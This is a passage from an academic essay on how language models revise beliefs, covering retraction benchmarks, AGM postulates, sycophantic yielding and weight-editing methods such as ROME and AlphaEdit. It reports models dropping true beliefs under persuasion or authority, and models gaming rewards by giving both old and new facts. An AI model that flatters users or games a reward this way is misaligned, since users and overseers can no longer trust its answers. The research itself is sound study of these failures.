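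Hedden's view suits a model that keeps nothing between conversations. The forgetful believer in Smith's case ended up with a credence of 0.86 instead of 0.57. On Hedden's view, 0.86 was correct, because the believer's evidence no longer included the fact that the report didn't come from Oslo. If an application puts that fact back into the model's context, the correct credence is 0.57.

Hedden's preferred version depends on what he calls Uniqueness, the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of belief. If it supported several, Frank could move from one to another and be blameless at every moment. A provider could likewise replace one model with another that gives the opposite answer from the same evidence, and neither would have to be wrong. Hedden also mentions a weaker version, which only forbids being disposed to abandon one's credences for no reason,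 but he concedes that it may sometimes allow dramatic changes.

It is also hard to separate P from Eₜ in a language model. The context can count as evidence, but the weights contain both general expectations, which belong in a prior, and facts such as the capital of France, which nobody should be sure of without evidence. If those facts count as evidence, an engineer who edits one changes the model's evidence, and the model may be rational to believe the edited version. If they don't, the model believes them without evidence.

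On this view, a belief can also be rational after the evidence against it has been lost. Hedden considers people whose bias makes them forget the evidence against a claim, and holds that their belief in the claim need not be irrational once the bias has gone. Similarly, an application might drop the first half of a long conversation, including the user's correction of a birthday. By this standard, the model is not at fault for returning to the false date, though the application's designer may be.

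The best-known argument for norms across time is another Dutch book. In Hedden's example, a believer has a credence of 0.5 in E and a credence of 0.75 in H on the supposition that E is true, but will have a credence of only 0.65 in H after learning E. A bookmaker offers two bets beforehand and a third if E turns out to be true. Each is fair by the believer's credences at the time, so a penny is enough to make it attractive. Leaving out the pennies, the results in dollars are:

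| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | 0 | −5 | Not offered | −5 |
| E and H are true | 25 | 5 | −35 | −5 |
| E is true, H is false | −75 | 5 | 65 | −5 |

Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people can each act rationally and both end up worse off. He thinks the same can happen to one person's earlier and later selves. This is a reasonable view of two separate conversations with a model, since they may share no information. But if a company has the model place bets in both conversations, the company still bears the combined loss.

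Hlobil (2015) objects in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* that there are norms for reasoning, and therefore norms for how beliefs should change over time. *A Reply to the Synchronist* also defends diachronic norms, understood as norms that govern processes. This objection may have less force for language models than for people, who often forget the early steps of an argument before they finish it. A model's written reasoning normally stays in its context, so Hedden could judge the conclusion against all the earlier steps at once. But a conclusion may follow from the written steps even if the model reached it another way, and checking whether it did requires looking at the process.

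## How well do models revise conclusions within a conversation?

When a user takes back an earlier claim, the chatbot receives the retraction as a new message, and the rest of the conversation stays the same. The model can still read the old claim, its own earlier answer and any reasoning that relied on the claim. It also keeps using the cached states for that text, because the retraction comes after it. In AGM theory, contraction removes a sentence from an agent's beliefs, whereas a language model has to stop relying on a sentence that is still in its context while continuing to rely on the sentences around it.

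### Withdrawing a reason

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked models to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one case, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. B is still the right answer, but now because of the score. In a matching case, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

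A program that works on explicit sentences and a language model go through this withdrawal differently:

| Step | Symbolic program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The premises alone, without the earlier answer | The whole conversation, including its own answer "B" |
| Finding the premise | Somebody specifies which premise to remove | The model has to match the user's wording to an earlier line |
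| Removing it | The program deletes "B has priority" | The line stays readable, and the model has to disregard it |
| Drawing the conclusion | The program applies the rule to the scores and gets B | The model may or may not compare the scores again |

(Strictly speaking, contraction would leave open who has priority. The task assumes that nobody has it unless the conversation says so.)

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models answered almost perfectly before the withdrawal. Afterwards they averaged 93.1% correct when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same.

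The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can get these cases right by wrongly ruling out B. If it takes the withdrawal to rule out B and picks the better of the other two, it will be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay the same. OLMo 3 7B came very close to this pattern, scoring 98.9% when the answer should change and 0.2% when it should stay the same. At the other extreme, Qwen3 32B scored 100% and 97.8%.

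Giving a brief reason before answering helped the models, which then kept the right answer 74.5% of the time. The written reasons also showed what went wrong. In one case, candidate S had 837 points and candidate X had 774. After the user withdrew S's priority, two Gemma models stated the fallback rule correctly but dropped S from the comparison and chose X for having "the highest score at 774". Two Qwen models kept S in the comparison and answered correctly.

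The other three tasks came from existing tests. In bAbI, the model must say where somebody is after a series of movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it must decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises. For example, the premises might be that Anne is blue and kind, that blue people are quiet, and that kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that Anne is quiet, because she is kind. The figures below are average percentages of correct answers.

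| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

On FOLIO cases where the answer should change, the models did better after the withdrawal than before it. The correct new answer is always "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" whenever a user withdraws something will score well on these cases without checking any premises. The ProofWriter scores are low partly because the models are weak at logic. They got barely half of the original questions right. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the selection task but kept the right answer in only 41% of the FOLIO cases and 28% of the ProofWriter cases.

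Park and colleagues then tried to close the gap by telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence. This raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on selection cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 7.0 points, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with revision. Averaged over all four tasks, the gains were 3.2 points for the specific instruction and 1.4 for the general advice.

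One possible explanation is that a model's earlier answer distracts it. To test this, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. They blocked it only at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. In the selection cases where the answer should stay the same, hiding the earlier answer changed accuracy by only 0.9 points on average, whereas hiding the original evidence lowered it by 12.3. The effect of hiding the earlier answer varied widely between models, raising accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3 4B and lowering it by 18 for Gemma 3 4B. Information from the hidden text could still reach the answer through other positions, so the experiment can't establish whether a model re-examined the evidence.

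Fine-tuning worked far better. After training on examples of withdrawals with the right answers, Qwen3 14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the selection cases where the answer should stay. Training on each of the four tasks raised scores on such cases in that task by 32 to 53 points on average. But models trained only on the selection task gained 2 to 6 points on the others, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO. The models probably learnt mostly how to do a particular task, rather than a general habit of checking what still supports a conclusion.

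### Testing the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, directly tests whether seven models satisfy the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were leading reasoning models in early 2025. All seven satisfied Success (accepting the new information) and Consistency (avoiding self-contradiction) at high rates.

*AGM-Bench* found that models systematically violated Inclusion, which requires that revised beliefs contain only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. If the two contradict each other, every sentence follows from them, so the postulate rules nothing out. A model can therefore violate Inclusion, in its strict form, only when the new information is compatible with what it already believes. That should be the easy case, because the model doesn't have to give up any beliefs and only has to avoid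 adding conclusions that don't follow. *AGM-Bench* describes the postulate more loosely as minimal change, so its count of violations may include other unnecessary changes.

The models also violated what the benchmark calls Preservation, the requirement that unrelated beliefs stay as they are. The six basic postulates don't guarantee Preservation in this sense, which is closer to the relevance conditions logicians added later. But a user would surely care about it more than about most of the six.

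When models revised their conclusions repeatedly, they made two opposite errors. They kept using retracted information, and they gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect. The reasoning models were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. *AGM-Bench* measured this deterioration but not its cause. One possible reason is that each revision leaves another outdated statement in the context, and a reasoning model adds long passages that rely on those statements.

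### When should a conclusion survive new information?

An earlier test produced a similar imbalance with premises that users add rather than withdraw. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, a set of questions called Belief-R. In one question, the model is told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late there. If the test then adds that having textbooks to read would also keep her there late, the conclusion should stay the same. If the added premise is instead that she will study late there if the library stays open, the model should answer that she may or may not, because the library might be closed.

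Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and averaged each model's accuracy on questions that required updating a conclusion and questions that required keeping it. The best scored about 50%, which a model could also get by always keeping its first conclusion or always switching to "may or may not". Models that were good at updating tended to be bad at keeping a conclusion, and asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

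However, some of these answers would be scored differently under AGM theory. The premise about the library staying open doesn't contradict anything the believer already accepts, so by the Vacuity postulate the believer should add it and drop nothing. In classical logic, having an essay to write still implies that she will study late. The expected answer is instead based on human judgment. The psychologist Ruth Byrne reported in 1989 that people tend to suspend the conclusion when they hear such a premise, and Belief-R kept only questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

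People presumably assume that "if she has an essay to finish" leaves out obvious conditions, such as the library being open. A model that kept the conclusion may have read the sentence too literally, but its logic was sound. Belief-R is therefore good evidence that the models of 2024 didn't revise as people do, but weaker evidence that they broke the rules of belief revision.

### Training a model to track the evidence

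*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids such disputes with BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a program can work out the right answer at every turn. In one of its two tasks, the model receives a list of possible rules and has to say which remain possible as examples come in. In the other, it does the same for faults in an electrical circuit.

Suppose the possible rules are that three numbers are in ascending order, that they add up to more than 10, and that they are all even. The model learns that 2, 4, 6 fits the hidden rule, which leaves all three possibilities. Then it learns that 3, 8, 1 doesn't fit. Those numbers add up to 12, so the rule about the sum is out and the other two remain. A later message corrects this and says that 3, 8, 1 does fit. The model must now restore the rule about the sum and drop the other two. A model that had kept only its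 current list of possible rules, without the examples behind it, could not work this out, for the same reason that Abe and Bob's shared conclusions did not determine how each of them would revise.

BeliefTrack distinguishes three failures. A model may change its list when new examples add no information, fail to update it after a correction, or change it because of irrelevant remarks. These remarks flatter the model's current answer, cite an authority that contradicts the evidence, or put the model under time or emotional pressure. Appeals to authority worsened performance the most.

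Xu and colleagues compared an untrained model, the same model with detailed instructions for tracking the evidence, and versions trained by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded a model for the overlap between its list L and the correct list C:

reward = |L ∩ C| / |L ∪ C|

If only the rule about the sum is possible and the model also lists ascending order, the reward is 1/2. These are the failure rates of Qwen3.5 9B, in percent, where one failure in any of several repeated runs counts as a failure for the whole case:

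| Task and failure | Untrained | Instructions only | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: needless change | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rules: missed correction | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rules: swayed by remarks | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits: needless change | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Circuits: missed correction | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
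| Circuits: swayed by remarks | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

Reinforcement learning reduced failures by 70.9% on average across the experiments, whereas instructions sometimes made them more common. The training contained no irrelevant remarks, yet it made the models much better at ignoring them. What the models learnt from rules also carried over to circuits, and vice versa, whereas most of what Park and colleagues' models learnt did not. But BeliefTrack's two tasks both ask for a list of the remaining hypotheses, and this shared format may explain part of the transfer.

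The failures may also arise partly after the model has weighed the evidence. When Xu and colleagues asked an untrained model to rank all the hypotheses, its top choice was sometimes a hypothesis it had not listed as possible.

### Whose mistake is it?

Models also revise differently depending on where a claim seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the step word for word as a message from the user, as the output of a calculator, or as an entry in the system's memory. They recorded whether the model explicitly said the step was wrong.

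In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model flagged the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged arithmetic errors that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it flagged 87% of them when they also appeared as a memory.

Repetition alone does not explain the increase. In a control experiment, repeating the error inside the model's reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. With Qwen2.5 72B, putting the repeated error between neutral tags raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and labelling the error as a memory raised the rate to 70%. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

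Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check such a claim but haven't learnt that they can reject a sentence in their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error under every label. Many models worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the labels had little effect on final answers. The changes, of up to 17 points, were not statistically significant, although with 30 problems in each setting the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also used only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted, so its percentages don't describe ordinary use.

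In AGM theory, the result of a revision, K ∗ p, depends only on the old beliefs K and the new claim p, not on a label saying who made the claim. The same false multiplication should therefore have the same effect whoever wrote it. A sensible believer considers the source of a claim only as evidence of whether the claim is true. Anyone can check 5 × 16 without that evidence, and a believer who finds out that it is 80 should reject 96 from any source.

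### Yielding to a false correction

The Success postulate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* requires without exception that a believer who revises by A then believes A. Suppose a user tells a model that the capital of Spain is Barcelona, and the model accepts this, gives up its belief that the capital is Madrid, and adjusts everything that depended on that belief. The model has satisfied Success, and perhaps the other five basic postulates, but it has replaced a true belief with a false one because the user said so.

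The models that Sokol and colleagues argued with eventually abandoned claims as secure as 2 + 2 = 4 or suspended judgment about them. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried different persuasive strategies on six models and found the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, extremely compliant. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports shifts in larger models too. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed a great deal under debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' stated beliefs and behavior didn't always shift together, so some of the change may have been only in what they said.

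A bare assertion is much less effective than sustained argument, at least when the model can check the claim. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim from a user, tool or memory at most 3.3% of the time on arithmetic and logic problems they had already solved. Adding one sentence that told Qwen2.5 72B to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate to 70%. Following that instruction is not obviously a mistake, because the model may have been reasoning from a supposition, as on Bonanno's reading of AGM theory, and a supposition doesn't have to be true. It becomes a fault if the reader takes the answer for the model's own view.

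For learning, the better standard is one on which the believer may reject an input. Bayesian conditioning shows how this can work. Suppose a model's credence that Barcelona is the capital of Spain is 0.001. A user would say so with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, perhaps as a joke or a test. After reading the message, the credence should be

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05

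The model should become slightly less sure about Madrid and keep its answer. Now suppose that Max Schrems types in his date of birth, to which the model previously gave a credence of 0.01. He would give this date with probability 0.5 if it were right. If it were wrong, the probability of his giving this particular date would be tiny, say 0.001, because there are so many other wrong dates he could have given. The credence rises to

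(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The same rule leads the model to reject one correction and accept the other. If it revised its conclusions successfully, it would accept both, and if it followed a general policy of distrusting users, it would reject both.

AGM theory can reach a similar result if the input is "the user says that p" instead of p. The model should always accept that the user said it, so the Success postulate holds. Whether the model also comes to believe p then depends on its other beliefs, including how reliable users are about such things. Judging that reliability becomes the hard part, and AGM theory doesn't explain how to do it. If the user repeats the claim ten times, the model learns ten facts about what the user said but gains hardly any further evidence for p, so a model that gives way on the tenth repetition has counted the same testimony many times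 over.

*BeliefShift* (2026) similarly distinguishes revision caused by new evidence from sycophantic drift, in which a model's belief moves towards the user's without new information. A benchmark needs both true and false corrections to tell the two apart, because the model that revises least will score best if every correction is false, and the one that revises most will score best if every correction is true. The high Success rates in *AGM-Bench* are a merit because its scenarios supply information for the model to accept, but accepting claims that readily would be a weakness in a chatbot that strangers talk to. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out irrelevant remarks may also ignore legitimate corrections from users.

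### Do the failures count against the theory?

A rule can still apply to someone who breaks it. People often reason badly about conditionals and probabilities, but few conclude that people are exempt from logic. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A model that abandons B for no reason could be irrational, because it revises badly, or arational, because it isn't revising at all, and the failure rate alone can't show which.

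The pattern of errors suggests that OLMo 3 7B was revising its conclusions. A model that was not revising would probably give answers with little relation to what the user had withdrawn. OLMo 3 7B responded to the withdrawal almost every time, and its answers fit the rule of dropping the candidate whose priority the user had withdrawn. It may have taken "Withdraw 'B has priority'" to mean that B had withdrawn. If so, it revised correctly on the wrong input, and AGM theory takes the input as given.

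The effect of training also counts against the view that language models are the wrong kind of system for these norms. The same architecture that failed most BeliefTrack cases passed most of them after a few hundred training steps, including many in a task it had not trained on. A sceptic can reply that the models learnt to imitate the results of revision in a few formats, and the poor transfer in Park and colleagues' experiments supports this. But someone who assesses a model only by its answers would need a reason not to count reliable imitation as revision.

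These tests also provide much of what a language model normally lacks: premises written out in the context, a correction labeled as one, and usually a single right answer that requires no entrenchment ranking. When a user names the premise to withdraw, the model doesn't have to choose which belief to give up, as it would in the Smith case. A model's beliefs about Madrid or Schrems are even harder to revise, because they come from its weights, which contain no list of premises for it to check.

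AGM theory is a fair standard for conversations that contain their own premises, and by that standard most of the models in these studies revised badly. Most of them are small or more than a year old. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the more reliable of two conflicting sources, which suggests that the best current models may do considerably better. However, weighing two sources is a different task from continuing to believe B when the first reason for it no longer holds.

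## What happens when one fact is edited in a model's weights?

If Max Schrems corrects his birthday in a chat with ChatGPT, the correction lasts only for that chat. To change the date ChatGPT gives to everyone, OpenAI would have to change the model's weights. The aim of model editing is to correct a single fact like this without changing anything else. Researchers have mostly tried it on models with public weights, which anyone can download and alter. No single number among the billions in a model's weights represents a birthday, so an editor first has to work out which numbers to change.

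### How an edit works

Model-editing methods represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in", and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o∗, such as Paris.

The next step is to find where in the model to make the change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that it usually failed to answer "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state to its original value. If that brings "Seattle"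 back, the restored state matters for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, and little from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

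A feed-forward part ends with a matrix W, which turns one list of numbers, k, into another, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v is what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they need its key k∗ and a new value v∗. They get k∗ by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaging the resulting keys. They find v∗ by searching for a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output. They also penalise values that change how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", since the edit might otherwise stop the model from describing it as a tower.

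What remains is to make W return v∗ for k∗ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ k∗)

Ŵ is the new matrix, and the symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap between the desired value v∗ and the current value Wk∗, divided by a number that scales the change so that Ŵk∗ = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗. C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other text. It measures how strongly those keys point in each direction in the space of keys. The change is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one.

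A small example shows what C does. Keys have two numbers, values have one, and W is (2, 3). The key to edit is (1, 1), for which W returns 5, and the editor wants 10. Of the five other keys in the store, four are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula adds (1, 4) to W. The new matrix, (3, 7), returns 10 for (1, 1). The value for the common key (1, 0) rises only from 2 to 3, while the value for the rare key (0, 1) rises from 3 to 7. Adding 2.5 to both numbers in W would also have produced 10, but it would have raised the value for the common key by 2.5 instead of 1.

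Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts to implant. The figures for GPT-2 XL are percentages of cases.

| | Prefers the new object, edited wording | Prefers the new object, other wordings | Keeps the right object for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

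When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change what it wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The edit affected text beyond the original prompt, but the model filled in details that nobody had supplied. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims that are probably false, so an edit that removes one hallucination could introduce others. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, and changing that answer takes a separate edit.

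ROME keeps the disturbance to other facts small, but small disturbances add up over thousands of edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove them altogether. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that keeps only the directions those keys don't use, so that PK₀ = 0. Any change Δ to the weights then passes through P first:

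(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the tiny case, if all the other keys were (1, 0), AlphaEdit would change only the second number of W.

After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B rated the new object more likely than the original in 98.9% of CounterFact cases with AlphaEdit and 64.4% with ROME. It kept the right object for similar subjects 67.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 49.4% with ROME, compared with 89.5% before editing. The equation protects only the sampled keys. Even that protection is approximate, because few directions are completely unused and Fang and colleagues have to count nearly unused ones as free.

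### Where belief revision comes back in

The formulas specify what the model should say about the Space Needle but not what else should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that editing is a form of belief revision and so inherits its unsolved problems, of which they list twelve.

One problem concerns background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. If every raven seen so far was black and the apple is the last object in the world left to examine, it proves the claim, but if trillions of objects remain, it hardly matters. People with different background beliefs can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact.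 To judge whether an edited model has drawn the right conclusions, researchers would need to know what it believed about related matters before the edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked this.

New information can also fit many possible worlds. Suppose an editor makes a model believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability the model should now give to Obama being American. In AGM theory, an entrenchment ranking determines the choice, as in the Oslo example, but an editor who supplies only the new sentence has not supplied a ranking. The problem is worse for absurd edits. If a model is edited to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock.

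Simple denials raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many places they could live instead. ROME can't express such an edit, because it needs a new object. It can't carry out the erasure that Schrems also asked for, which would be a contraction. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearning, which trains a model to lose information, as the same mathematical problem as editing, but with a neutral target instead of a new fact. That comes closer to contraction, although somebody still has to decide what counts as neutral.

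Another problem is that edits lack context. A typical edit consists of the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person told this by a friend would ask how the friend knew and whether somebody had moved the tower. Whether it was moved matters because a tower moved last year would still have stood in Seattle during the 1962 World's Fair, while one that had always been in London would not. Editing also imposes the Success postulate, since the algorithm runs until the model gives the new answer. Hase and colleagues point out that developers don't always want this, and may, for example, want a model to resist weight changes that strip out its safety training.

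The most basic objection is that models may never have learnt how to update their beliefs. The pre-training text and the ratings used afterwards are fixed, so neither requires a model to take in a new fact and adjust its other beliefs to fit. An edit that makes "Cowboy Carter" more likely after "Beyoncé's latest album is" amounts to a little more next-word training, and there is no obvious reason why it should rationally change what the model believes about Beyoncé.

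Hase and colleagues reply to their own objection with a 2024 finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. During fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from the kinds of text that had proved useful for predicting later text. This looks like a learned tendency to trust reliable sources, so training may produce some capacity for revision. But the tendency can only work when claims come from sources of different quality. ROME computes its change from a formula and attaches no source to it, so the tendency cannot apply to a ROME edit.

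Two of the other problems concern whether there is a single believer to edit, since a model might simulate many characters or merely store text like a database. Another matters directly to Schrems, who wants to replace a falsehood with a truth. Nearly all tests of editing do the reverse, and earlier work by Hase found that implanting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

### A test with known answers

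To measure how far an edit should spread, Hase and colleagues generated a corpus for which the right answers can be calculated. It contains 204 million tokens about people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database. Some facts in it depend on others; for example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied. The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

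They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to serve as an ideally rational believer. It works out the probability of an occupation by averaging over the schools a person may have attended:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a woman studied at an architecture school and a 0.1 probability that she studied at a law school, and that 70% of the architecture graduates and 10% of the law graduates are architects. The probability that she is an architect is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. An edit then raises the probability that she studied law to 0.95. The probability that she is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13.

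The researchers then edited the language model and compared its answers with those of the Bayesian model. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model still favoured producer. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the Bayesian model.

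| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| All edits: edited fact | 96 | 100 |
| All edits: dependent fact | 93 | 76 |
| Edits that should change the dependent answer: edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| Edits that should change the dependent answer: dependent fact | 97 | 1 |

The right answer changed and the model apparently kept the old one, so the fall from 97% to 1% doesn't mean that it lost its knowledge of occupations. The edits also hardly affected answers about other people in the corpus, but they were too precise, because they changed only the answer to the edited prompt.

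One objection to the Bayesian standard is that it derives a person's occupation from their school, and uses sentences about that person's own occupation only as part of the statistics for the school's graduates. But the language model was trained on many sentences stating that person's occupation. In terms of belief bases, it may have held the occupation in its own right, as Abe held his belief about the member of parliament's vote, and could then reasonably keep it when the school changed. Keeping it would still be a mistake in the invented world, because the researchers generated occupations from schools, and a model that had learnt how that world works would have learnt this too. Outside the experiment, though, keeping the job would often be right, because real people's jobs are usually better documented than the link between their jobs and their schools.

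There are other reasons not to generalise from the 1%. The model was tiny and already incoherent before it was edited, and it had apparently never learnt what "not" and "or" mean. The editing method was a form of fine-tuning rather than ROME, although it also makes a rank-one change and other studies had found it competitive with ROME.

Thomas Hofweber is an author of both this test and *Are Language Models Rational?*, which holds that an edit happens to a model from outside and is neither rational nor irrational. The two are compatible if the test measures how well the edited model's beliefs fit together, not the process that produced them.

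### What the subject's name sets off

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with each of nine recent methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

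When AlphaEdit was used to edit CounterFact facts into Llama, the model gave the new object after the plain prompt in 95.6% of cases and after the negated prompt in 73.1%. When the edited-in sentence was a denial, the model still asserted what it denied in 83.0% of cases after the plain prompt. Anyone who tried to clear Arve Hjalmar Holmen's name by editing in a sentence that he did not murder his children could therefore make the model more likely to say that he did.

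How these methods choose their key explains much of this. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit changes a layer's output at that name, so it pushes towards "English" equally in both sentences. Later steps could still take the "not" into account, but often they don't.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets, but their figures are more mixed. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, with AlphaEdit, the new object appeared after 65.4% of the plain prompts but only 4.2% of the negated ones. Some of the failures elsewhere may come from a general weakness at completing negative sentences, which unedited models could share.

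Their other test, which is harder to explain away, was to ask the edited models whether the new fact, written out in full, was true or false. With AlphaEdit on Qwen, the new object appeared after 86.0% of the CounterFact prompts, but the model called the same statement true only 31.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model may lean towards "false" in general, but the low figure also suggests that something in it still favoured the old fact and affected its answers when the question took a different form.

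The subject's name also triggers the new answer to questions the edit wasn't about. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested models edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once. When asked a different question about the same subject, the models ranked the new object above the right answer in 70% to 75% of cases. When asked the same question about a different subject, they did so in about 20%. The models had learnt something closer to an association between Darrieux's name and English than to a fact about her mother tongue.

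Luo and colleagues looked for side effects of AlphaEdit in 13 models with up to 123 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, they found a 35% rate of unintended changes to related facts and a 30% rate of new contradictions. For example, a model might say in one context that Paris is the capital of Germany and in another that it is the capital of France. Edits to broad concepts succeeded less often than edits to particular items, however much data the researchers used. This resembles entrenchment, which protects general beliefs more than particular ones, but it may only be because changing a broad concept requires changing many other answers.

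### Whether the edit lasts

Even an edit that works on the test prompt may not survive a full answer. In standard tests, researchers feed the model the opening tokens of the correct answer and check whether it predicts the next one. In ordinary use a model reads its own earlier words instead, and it can start with the new fact and then return to the old. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, let edited models answer freely and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, AlphaEdit was right 18.7% of the time. Fang and colleagues had reported 94.5% for the same model and dataset under the standard test. (Li and colleagues also made their edits one at a time instead of in batches, which may have done more damage.)

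Their remedy is to edit first and consolidate afterwards. In the editing stage, they fine-tune a few feed-forward layers on reasoning the model wrote, with the new fact as its conclusion, and they limit how much each step can change the model. In the consolidation stage, the model answers each question several times in full, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that are correct and don't contradict themselves. Without a reward for leaving out irrelevant material, the model learnt to give both the old and the new fact, an answer that counted as correct.

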